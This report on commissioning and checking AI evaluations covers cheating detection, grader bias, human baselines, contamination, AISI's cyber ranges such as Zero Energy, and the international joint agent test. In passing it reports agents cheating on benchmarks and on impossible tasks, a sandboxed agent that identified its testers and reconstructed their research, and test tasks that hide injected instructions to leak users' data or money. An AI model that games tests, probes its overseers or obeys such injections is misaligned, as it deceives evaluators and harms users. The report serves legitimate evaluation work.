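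CAISI used a panel of models to search for cheating. Each model received a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what did and did not count. The models became noticeably more reliable once they also had the intended solution. CAISI started with models that flagged too much, because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the models missed. CAISI and AISI have since set out their methods in a joint paper, and AISI and Meridian Labs have released Inspect Scout, a free tool that lets a small institute do this work without writing its own software. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes both the paper and the tool.

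### Grading the grader

Some commissioned tests use AI models to grade open-ended answers. These graders tend to favour long answers and answers from models in their own family, as UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains. A commissioner needs to know how large these biases are in a particular test.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, AISI's statistical framework for this purpose, estimate the grader's bias and the agents' performance together. Both people and the grading model score the same answers, say from 1 to 10. The method assumes that each answer has a position φ on a hidden continuous scale:

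φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × agent

Here "grader" is +1 for the grading model and −1 for a person, and "agent" is +1 for agent A and −1 for agent B. Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into the ten scores, and the probability of a score of *j* or lower is 1 / (1 + e^(φ − cⱼ)), where cⱼ is the cutpoint just above *j*. The method estimates the β values and the cutpoints from the data and gives an uncertainty range for each.

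Suppose the pass mark is 7, and the cutpoint between 6 and 7 is at zero. A typical repair of the library script is at φ = 0.5 when an engineer grades it and at φ = −0.5 when the model does, so β₁ is −0.5. The engineer passes such a repair 62% of the time, and the model passes it 38% of the time. If the model is equally strict with both agents, its strictness doesn't change their ranking, but any claim about how often they succeed will be badly wrong.

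To detect favouritism, the equation needs an extra term that lets the grader's strictness vary by agent. If engineers give agents A and B an average of 6 each, and the grading model gives A 5 and B 4, it is strict with both but also favours A by a point. It may favour A because the same developer made both A and the grader, or only because A writes longer answers. Adding answer length to the equation helps distinguish these explanations.

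The framework also improves on simple measures of agreement. If an engineer scores three answers 8, 7 and 9 and the grading model scores them 6, 5 and 7, an agreement statistic may be very low, although both rank the answers in the same order. A buyer could correct for a constant two-point gap, but not for random disagreement of the same size.

Dubois and colleagues use simulated data in all their examples, which show how to measure bias but not how biased any real grader is. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a RAND tool for testing model graders, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which such graders agreed with people almost as well as people agree with each other. So there is no reason to reject model graders outright, but a supplier that uses one should deliver a set of human scores with it.

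### Doubts about human baselines

METR measures an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people, so an error in the human times carries over to its estimate of the agent. In May 2025, abstractapplic, a contributor to METR's HCAST suite of software tasks, criticised those times in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The notes point out that METR's testers could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that most had to stop after eight hours. METR then averaged only the times of successful attempts.

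Say five engineers try a hard task. Two finish, after five and seven hours, and the other three are still working when time runs out at eight. The successful attempts average six hours, but a typical engineer needs more than eight. An agent that completes the task would get credit for six hours' work instead of more than eight, so this flaw makes agents look weaker than they are.

Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's authors, replied in the comments that the team had made about as few tasks as would give acceptable margins of error, because good tasks are very expensive. He added that METR had already spent more than $150,000. After hearing from the authors, the contributor substantially revised the post but kept the criticism of the baselines.

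METR (2026) returned to the question in January and accepted that counting failed attempts as evidence of a longer task would raise the measured times. It had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group, suggests that one reason was METR's pay scheme, which rewarded testers for guessing or giving up early and moving on to a more profitable task. This supports METR's decision to some extent, since quitting for money is weak evidence of how hard a task was. But it also means the people who finished were not a random selection.

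Baseline times can also err in the other direction. METR's testers were skilled professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would have been faster, so their times would make the tasks look shorter. METR thinks that different conventions about baselines could change its estimates by a factor of more than 1.25. That effect may be small compared with that of the token budget, which changed AISI's estimates for cyber tasks about sevenfold. A commissioner can avoid many of the problems with baselines by paying testers for their time whether or not they succeed, and by asking for the record of every attempt, including the failures.

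### Recognised tests and irrelevant ones

A commissioner will find it harder to tell whether a model treated a test as a test, because its output may not show that it noticed. Making a test fairer can also make it easier to recognise as a test. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told agents they would "fail the interview" if they looked up exploits, and the new ones say that an attempt will be judged a failure if the agent breaks the rules. Clear rules are still worth having, but no real attacker would give an agent such instructions. A tester could run some tasks with and without the rules and compare the agent's behaviour. Unchanged behaviour would be only weak evidence that the agent didn't treat the task as a test, because the mock network may already have revealed that it was one.

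Whether a test measures the right thing is mostly a matter of argument. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), by staff of Pattern Labs, the AISI supplier now called Irregular, recommends modelling the threat first and designing the evaluation from that model. It also notes that there is no agreed definition of a good evaluation. A buyer can at least require the supplier to write down each step of its argument that the test measures the right thing. For a test of attacks on power stations, the steps might cover who the attacker is, which part of the attack they can't do today, and why an agent that passes the task could do that part for them. A power station expert can then dispute a particular step.

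### Who checks the institutes?

Outsiders can find flaws in public benchmarks, as they did with the loophole in τ-bench and the broken tasks in OSWorld. Because people who submit results to SWE-bench's leaderboard also publish their transcripts, users could work out how much one loophole had affected past scores. Outsiders cannot check a private suite this way, so keeping tasks secret to prevent them from leaking into training data also makes their bugs harder to find. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that an institute publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private.

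AISI has also paid an outside organisation, SaferAI, to review its risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) values the direct award at £63,542.92. At an assumed but plausible rate of £800 a day, that would pay for about 80 days of work, which is enough to read documents and interview staff but probably not to test many of AISI's tasks. The notice describes the work in a single line and doesn't name the methods under review or require anyone to publish the findings.

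This is better than no review, and a specialist in risk modelling was a reasonable choice. But AISI's parent department chose and paid the reviewer, and AISI would rightly question a developer that did the same. A risk assessment can also use sound methods and still rest on faulty tasks, so reviewing the assessment doesn't replace auditing the tests.

The Centre for AI Measurement, which the UK government set up in 2026, could eventually help. However, its purpose is to speed up the creation of testing tools, and the government has not announced that it will inspect AISI's work. DSIT also created the Centre. Two institutes could audit samples of each other's private tasks more independently, since neither relies on the other for funding. They also have the right skills and security clearances.

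### An acceptance procedure

A buyer who has received 100 tasks and a report from a supplier could take five steps before paying in full. AISI's submission rules already cover some of these, such as unit tests for scorers.

1. *Rerun a sample.* The buyer's staff run the supplier's agent on perhaps 30 tasks, on their own computers. They should compare the results task by task, because with one run of each task a total near 56% has a standard error of about nine points and would reveal only a gross error. A task that always passes for the supplier and always fails for the buyer probably depends on something the supplier forgot to deliver. OSWorld's broken websites are good evidence for repeating this step each time the suite comes back into use.

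2. *Read transcripts.* The evidence from AISI and CAISI for this step is strong, but a small random sample isn't enough. If agents cheat in 4.8% of runs, reading 20 transcripts gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. If they cheat in 0.3%, the chance is 6%, and reaching 95% would take about 1,000 transcripts. So software should scan every transcript, and people should read the ones it flags. They should also read successful runs for shortcuts and failed ones for refusals and broken tools. If the supplier has explained each failure, as METR's guidelines require, the buyer can check the explanations against the transcripts.

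3. *Try to cheat.* The first agent to try is one that does nothing, since it costs almost nothing to run and would have exposed τ-bench. The buyer then instructs a capable agent to get the highest score it can without doing the work. The buyer can also plant a few tasks that are truly impossible, so that any pass is suspect. CAISI's *Background* cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who tested models this way and found that some leading ones cheated on most of the impossible tasks. BenchJack's results show that deliberate attacks find loopholes, but how many attempts are enough is a judgement.

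4. *Test the grader.* The buyer submits answers whose correct scores are already known. These should include wrong answers that look convincing and correct answers in an unusual form, such as a library table sorted by branch. Both kinds are needed, since the tests in SWE-bench Verified have rejected correct repairs and passed incorrect ones. For a model grader, people score a sample of the same answers. Fifty to a hundred is a sensible start, but the right number depends on how small a bias would matter.

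5. *Obtain an independent solution.* Someone who hasn't seen the supplier's solution attempts the task from the instructions alone. Zhu and colleagues recommend a worked solution for every task, and METR's practice was to have a second person try most of them. There is good evidence that experts can read a task and miss its flaws, as the three reviewers of each SWE-bench Verified task did. There seems to be no measurement of how many more flaws a second person finds by actually solving it, so this step rests mainly on experience and common sense. For tasks that take days, a buyer might do it for one in ten.

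These steps can find broken tasks, shortcuts and bad graders, but the buyer has to rely on the supplier's argument and expert advice to judge whether the model recognised the test and whether the skill tested matters for the threat.

The buyer also has to decide how many defects to tolerate. Even careful teams produce some bad tasks, so rejecting a whole suite over a few would be wasteful. A practical rule is to calculate the score with and without the disputed tasks. In the suite with 15 bad tasks, the two scores are 56% and 60%, and a conclusion that depends on that difference is too fragile to rely on. If removing the disputed tasks changes which model comes first, or moves a model across a threshold that matters for policy, the supplier should repair the tasks and rerun the test before anyone acts on the result.

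## How long does a commissioned task stay useful?

A task that passes every acceptance check can still be useless a year later. It becomes *saturated* when models solve it nearly every time, so it no longer shows which model is better. It becomes *contaminated* when its content reaches training data, so a model can pass from memory. Scores rise in both cases, but only contamination makes them overstate what a model can do.

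Tasks become less useful for measuring gains in ability as pass rates approach 100%. Suppose a model's chance of passing a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. If d rises from 0 to 1, the pass rate rises from 50% to 73%, and a tester needs about 32 tasks to detect the change. If d rises from 4 to 5, the pass rate rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a tester needs about 730 tasks to detect the same gain in ability. Faulty tasks can hide this saturation. If ten tasks in a suite of 100 are unsolvable, a model that passes all the others scores 90% and appears to have room for improvement.

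A task can be contaminated even if its answer never leaks. If the engineer who wrote the library task published a blog post about half-loaded records, the post could give away the harder fault.

The two problems are hard to tell apart from a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the 61-point gap may come from what the model had read about the older flaws, but the newer flaws may also be harder. A tester could check by running an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If the older model did equally well on both sets, memory would be the more likely explanation.

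### What happened to AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's 2024 standard for autonomy tasks set a target of 12 to 24 months before saturation. That target is a fair yardstick for cyber ranges too, although it wasn't written for them, because they take much longer to build than most tasks. AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it moved to custom-built networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

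| Reported | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
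| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so the range was not yet saturated, but AISI already expected that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded twice as often and also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems.

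At about the same time, AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks was becoming too easy to measure the newest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded in every run on all six tasks that take eight hours or more. It did so under a tight token limit, which AISI keeps partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

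AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run. AISI said the range "was solved the first time we used it", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

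GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The range still separates the two models by cost and speed, but not by success. It also separates both from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Contamination is an unlikely explanation because the range was new and private, AISI disabled internet access, and nobody had deliberately built in a route that could leak.

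However, the test conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI monitored for intruders or responded to them. One of Windows's standard protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on.

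A setup error also made the test easier by giving the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better scaffold or a bigger budget could well improve them. But the models skipped part of the intended attack, so the runs do not establish that they could complete the range as designed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

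### Which ranges did suppliers build?

AISI built Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The published accounts don't give a more detailed breakdown of the work.

The best evidence of who built the two earlier ranges is a note on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, in which AISI thanks the company for "designing and building the cyber ranges" for AISI's study of multi-step attacks. That study used two custom-built ranges, evidently The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, but AISI doesn't name them in the note or rule out other contributors. The "SpecOps" that won the British contract for enterprise ranges is probably SpecterOps. Hack The Box's contract covered critical infrastructure, which would fit Cooling Tower, but no published record seems to connect the company to that range.

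If The Last Ones came from the SpecOps contract, which ended in April 2025, it lasted about a year before a model completed it. That would be near the bottom of AISI's target range. The newest models could complete Zero Energy from the start.

### Keeping tasks out of training data

A canary string can reveal some leaks, and it lets a cooperative developer filter out any file containing it before training. Black and colleagues ask every task author to include the same string, unaltered, so if a model reproduces it, the tester can't tell which task to replace.

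An author who has to share a worked solution can put it in a password-protected archive. A program that collects web text for training will probably not open the archive, even if the password is printed next to it, but an agent with internet access might.

AISI's ban on showing range tasks to models that log conversations gives stronger protection, but it makes the tasks' difficulty harder to judge. A supplier that complies by using an open-weight model is testing with a model weaker than the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A task that the supplier's model fails may therefore already be easy for the best closed model, which nobody will discover until delivery.

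Held-out questions can reveal contamination as well as prevent it. Suppose a buyer randomly splits 200 questions into public and private halves, and a model scores 80% on the public half and 60% on the private half. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 6 points, so a 20-point gap is strong evidence that the public half has leaked. With only 25 questions in each half, the standard error would be nearly 13 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

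NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas on held-out data that NIST provides exclusively for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 27 July). NIST keeps the data, so developers can't practise on it. It has long tested face recognition this way: developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The protection is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the questions have to be sent there.

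The developer may also be able to work out which traffic is a test. In April 2026, AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. Even though AISI had taken countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. However well the tester hides the tasks, it therefore still needs a contract that limits what the developer may store.

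### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes outsiders depend on the institute to report its own mistakes. AISI disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy, so readers could discount the result. If AISI had missed the error, no outside researcher could have run the range and found it. Other experts also can't check whether the network was as well defended as AISI believed, which matters a great deal when the main finding is that a model broke into a hardened network.

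An institute could reduce this drawback by publishing tasks once they no longer need protection, which is later than when a frontier model first solves them. UK AISI still used The Last Ones to follow open-weight models after closed ones had beaten it, and those results would mean less if the solution were public. If an institute waited to publish a task until open-weight models had caught up, it could use the task to track them until then, and outsiders could still look for faults afterward. Some solutions would have to stay private even then, because they would help real attackers.

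### Designs that last longer

Black and colleagues describe adjustable difficulty as ideal. A program could generate a new library task for each run, with a different number of branches and different faults. A memorised answer would then be useless, though a model could still learn the general method. If models solved the version with two faults every time, the institute could switch to one with five.

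In a cyber range, the institute can vary the defences. In April AISI planned to add endpoint protection, active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had endpoint protection but no active response, so AISI can still make the network harder without replacing all of it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* offers a way to score the difficulty of a whole attack scenario instead of its separate steps. A buyer could use these scores to specify how much harder the next version should be, once somebody has checked that higher scores go with lower success rates.

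Leaving out a planted route makes a range more realistic and removes a solution that could leak, but it also leaves the evaluator without a worked solution to prove that the range can be solved. If the Astra models had failed on Zero Energy as GPT-5.6 Sol did, AISI could not have known whether all three were too weak or no route existed. As researchers publish new flaws in the software, a range frozen at one date will also get easier for models trained later. Updating the software prevents this but changes the test.

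Scoring partial progress makes a hard test informative before any model can pass it. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. Before April, every model would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail basis, even though Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten runs raised that average by completing all 32. The other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus.

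Such scores let a buyer commission a task well beyond current models' abilities. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If a range's first milestone takes an expert one hour and its full attack takes 32 hours, models improving at that rate would go from reaching the milestone to completing the attack in five doublings, or about two years. A pass-or-fail score would show no progress for most of that time. Two years is an optimistic estimate, though, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend by a wide margin.

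### Budgeting for a 12-month life

If tasks stay useful for 12 months, an institute that wants 100 useful tasks at all times has to replace all of them every year. AISI offered £3,000–15,000 for a bounty task, and at those prices the replacements would cost £300,000–1.5 million a year, or half that if tasks lasted 24 months.

Shorter useful lives raise costs more for ranges, because models keep improving while the supplier builds the task. Suppose a range costs £500,000 (an invented figure), choosing a supplier takes three months and building takes five. If the buyer fixes the difficulty at the start and models catch up 24 months later, the range is useful for 16 months, and keeping one in service costs £375,000 a year. If models catch up after 12 months, the range is useful for only four, so the buyer needs three a year, at £1.5 million. Halving the time models take to catch up therefore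 quadruples the annual cost, to nearly a fifth of the American centre's whole budget.

Running the tests adds little to this. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price come to about $2,000.

A buyer can save more by shortening the delay. A single contract for several successive ranges requires only one competition. Each later range would then be useful for seven months instead of four, and the yearly cost would fall to about £860,000. The supplier should set the difficulty as late as possible and revise it just before delivery, after testing a current frontier model on the range under a no-logging agreement.

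Buyers also save money by replacing only the exhausted parts of a suite. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the firm's individual tasks in network attack simulation and vulnerability research, but 52% in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A buyer with that suite would need new tasks in the first two categories but could keep the evasion tasks.

A government could also subscribe to a commercial range. Hack The Box regularly adds environments to its AI Range to reflect new vulnerabilities and attack patterns, according to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (2026). Many customers share the cost of these updates, but some of them are AI laboratories, so a government would need to know which environments the laboratories had already used. The institute could use a subscription for routine tests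 and spend its own money on a few private ranges. Holding back part of each year's budget for an unplanned replacement would also be prudent, since AISI misjudged how long Zero Energy would last.

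## Can results from different contractors and institutes be compared?

An institute that replaces its tasks every year and buys them from several suppliers will soon have scores from tests designed by different teams. Suppose one contractor reports that a model passed 60% of its tasks, and another reports that a different model passed 50%. The institute can't tell from these percentages alone whether the first model is better or whether the second contractor wrote harder tasks, allowed fewer tokens or counted crashed runs as failures.

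### What has to match

| Condition | How two contractors testing data repair could differ |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One uses tables with a single fault, the other tables with two |
| Model version | One tests the April release, the other the June release |
| Scaffold | One summarises old messages, the other deletes them |
| Tools | Only one agent can run Python |
| Compute budget | One allows 2.5 million tokens per run, the other 50 million |
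| Attempts | One reports the average of ten runs, the other counts a task as passed if any of the ten succeeds |
| Grader | One checks the table with a program, the other asks a model |
| Excluded runs | One drops runs that crashed, the other counts them as failures |

The seemingly minor choices in the last rows can affect a score more than the model does. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts on every task scores 30% if its ten runs are averaged, and 97% if one success in ten runs is enough to count a task as solved. The rule for crashed runs can also change a score substantially, as in Inspect's four-sample example.

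Even models with the same name may differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies hosting the same model can serve it with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save memory or accepts shorter inputs. The Network suggests checking a few results against published ones before the main run.

### The Network's joint test of agents

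*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough public attempt at a shared agent test, which the Network ran. Every member except the United States took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They wanted to learn more about testing methods than about the models, which the paper does not name.

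| | Leakage and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | UK |
| Who ran the agents | Singapore, with extra experiments by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Agents | Model A (large, closed) and Model B (smaller, open-weight) | Models E and F (both open) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode |
| Runs per task | 1 | 10 |
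| Scoring | Human annotators, compared with two judge models, C and D | Whether the agent found the hidden flag |

It was the Network's third joint exercise. The second, which reported in June 2025, tested conversation instead of agents and used a single judge model. The organisers learned from it to add another judge and to hide the judges' verdicts from the human annotators to avoid influencing them.

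In the leakage and fraud strand, some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others made an ordinary request but hid an instruction in a file or web page telling the agent to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. To pass, an agent had to behave safely and, if the request was ordinary, also do the job or ask a sensible question.

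The organisers took most tasks from public benchmarks and rewrote some of them so that an agent had to act instead of answering. They then translated the tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran everything in Moonshot, a testing framework similar to Inspect, and speakers of each language marked the results.

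Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. Model A did better in every language, but the results showed no other consistent pattern by risk or language. With 156 tasks and one run of each, a score near 46% has a standard error of four points, so many of the gaps between languages could be noise.

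The judge models often disagreed with the human annotators. Model C gave a different verdict in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23–41%. Both were usually more lenient than the annotators. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the annotators tended to fail it for going along with the request, while some judge models passed it because the harm was incomplete.

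### Where the institutes diverged

Singapore ran the main test alone, so the scaffold, tools and budget couldn't differ between countries. The institutes still reported different figures for the same runs. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's appendix, 59.53% in South Korea's and 60% in France's. No whole number of passes out of 156 gives 59.53%, so South Korea must have left out some tasks or averaged its figures differently.

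Japan passed Model B on seven of the 25 ordinary requests in English (28%), and Australia passed it on three (12%). Australia attributes the low rate mainly to failed tool calls. Both institutes had checked Singapore's English markings, and Seah and colleagues observe that some annotators forced every run into a pass or a fail, while others readily marked runs as impossible to assess. This inconsistency probably explains part of the difference between the two rates.

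The same label caused problems when comparing judges with human annotators. The common formula for the disagreement rate excludes runs that annotators couldn't assess. For Mandarin, Australia reports that Model D disagreed with annotators in 45% of fraud cases and 65% of leakage cases, but the main report gives 41% as the highest rate for any language. Australia attributes the high leakage figure partly to the runs that nobody could assess, so it seems to have counted them.

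Translation also changed the tasks themselves. Singapore's Hindi version replaced a Kenyan payment service with an Indian one. Canada wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools, but the agents sometimes turned the names back into English, and the tools then found no match. A table of pass rates by language also can't show whether a model is safer or less capable in a given language. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task but failed to finish it. Canada's team concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved.

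In the cybersecurity strand, the three testing institutes first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed different settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, but this finding applies to these fairly weak models and not to the stronger ones in AISI's later work. Repeating each task more than five times did little to reduce the uncertainty.

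The choice of benchmark affected scores the most. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. A contractor who tested only Model F on Intercode would therefore report a score about five times as high as one who tested only Model E, the stronger model, on Cybench.

The report also contradicts itself about *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Its analysis finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E and had little effect on Model F, but its closing recommendations reverse the two models. The detailed results support the analysis and suggest a reason for the difference, which is that Model F ran with two additional limits on random word choice that Model E lacked. Giving both models the same temperature therefore did not give them the same conditions.

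The exercise never measured how much the results depend on which institute runs the test, which is the biggest gap for a buyer. The report gives no separate baseline scores for the UK, the EU and Australia. If one institute's computers had been slightly misconfigured, the fault could have looked like an effect of whichever setting that institute was varying.

### A ten-point gap between two contractors

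Call the two contractors North and South. North tests model X on 50 tasks and reports 60%. South tests model Y on 50 different tasks and reports 50%. If the tasks are independent samples of the same kind of work, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −9 to +29 points. If the models were equally good and the tests equally hard, a gap of ten points or more in one direction or the other would still turn up about three times in ten.

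More tasks would reduce the noise. With about 190 tasks each, a ten-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance, but the buyer still wouldn't know whether it came from the models, the tasks or the contractors.

*Anchor tasks* are tasks that both contractors run, from the same files and under the same scoring rule. They remove differences in task difficulty, and they reduce noise because results are compared task by task. South Korea's results in the joint test show how much pairing can reduce noise. Its team matched 239 English runs with runs of the same tasks in Korean. Both runs passed in 62 pairs and both failed in 118. Only the English run passed in 50 pairs, and only the Korean run passed in 9. The English pass rate was therefore higher by 41 pairs, or 17 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is about 3.0 points when the runs are analysed as pairs, compared with about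 4.4 when they are treated as two unrelated sets.

If contractors' results matched up equally well, 100 anchor tasks would give a standard error of nearly 5 points, and 20 would give about 10. A handful of anchor tasks can therefore reveal a large mismatch, such as one caused by a broken tool, but can't show whether a ten-point gap is real.

Anchors still don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the contractor, because only North has tested X and only South has tested Y. In a *crossed design*, each contractor tests both models. Here are three possible sets of four scores, all consistent with the original 60% and 50%.

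| North, X | North, Y | South, X | South, Y | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% | X is the better model |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | South's test is harder or its setup weaker |
| 60% | 45% | 45% | 50% | Each contractor's setup suits the model it started with |

The third pattern is the hardest to establish because it depends on a difference between two differences. With 50 independent tasks per score, the standard error of that estimate is about 14 points, so the 20-point effect in the table would be suggestive at best. Using the same tasks for both models reduces the error here too.

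If the four scores suggest that the gap comes from the contractors, the buyer will want to know what they do differently. South can regrade North's transcripts with its own scorer, which needs no new runs. If the marks match, the grader isn't the cause. If the gap remains on the anchor tasks, the difficulty of the other tasks isn't the cause either. That leaves the scaffold, the tools or the budget.

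Crossing doubles the number of runs, and firms may not want to show their private tasks to a competitor. An institute can avoid the second problem by owning the anchors and lending them to each supplier, though this carries some risk of leaks.

### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

Real data are usually messier than four scores in a table. One contractor may run 20 tasks ten times each and another 80 tasks once, with only a few anchors in common. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains a statistical package that AISI built for such data. The package fits a *hierarchical model*, which accounts for which attempts belong to which task and which tasks belong to which subject.

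For outsourced tests, the model could take this form, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = average + model effect + task effect + evaluator effect

As in AISI's framework for checking graders, the effects add up on a scale without limits, where zero means a 50% chance of passing. Suppose the average is 0, model X adds 0.5 and a hard task subtracts 1. If North's setup adds 0.3, the total is −0.2 and X passes 45% of the time. If South's subtracts 0.3, the total is −0.8 and X passes 31% of the time. On an easy task that adds 1, the same two setups give 86% and 77%. The same difference between contractors therefore changes the pass rate by 14 percentage points on the hard task and 9 on the easy one, so a buyer can't make the results comparable by adjusting all of South's scores by a constant.

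The program estimates all the effects at once, with a range of uncertainty for each. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls estimates based on little data towards the average of similar ones. Say an agent passes all four of a contractor's tasks on database repair and about 60% of tasks on related subjects. A simple average gives it 100% for databases. If the program gives the related results the weight of ten tasks, its estimate is (4 + 6) / (4 + 10), or 71%, which seems a better guess at the agent's chance of passing a fifth database task.

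Luettgau and colleagues show how much an uneven mix of tasks can distort a total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES gives each subject equal weight and puts overall performance roughly midway between the two. Two contractors with identical results in each subject could easily report totals ten points apart just because their mixes of questions differed.

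The paper treats two models as equivalent if one model's uncertainty range lies wholly inside the other's. This rule needs care, because a model tested on five tasks has a range so wide that it will contain almost any other model's. A buyer should instead estimate the difference between the models and check whether every value in that estimate's uncertainty range is too small to matter.

The method also cannot make up for a bad design. If North tests only X and South only Y, with no other link between them, the analyst cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the evaluator. The program will still produce an answer, but it will depend on the analyst's starting assumptions. The joint test's HiBayES analysis of its cybersecurity runs included terms for the model, tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but the published account mentions no term for the institute.

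Good evidence supports taking the structure of the data into account. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that ignoring this structure can produce spurious differences between AI models. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates when data were scarce. The study promotes the HiBayES package, so it is not a neutral source, but its main point is standard in other sciences.

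It is less clear whether the analysis has to be Bayesian. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers mostly conventional methods for small samples, including corrections for errors by judge models, though one of its recommendations counts in favour of Bayesian methods. It says the choice between Bayesian and conventional methods matters much less than ending the usual practice of reporting no uncertainty or running statistics on a judge's raw scores.

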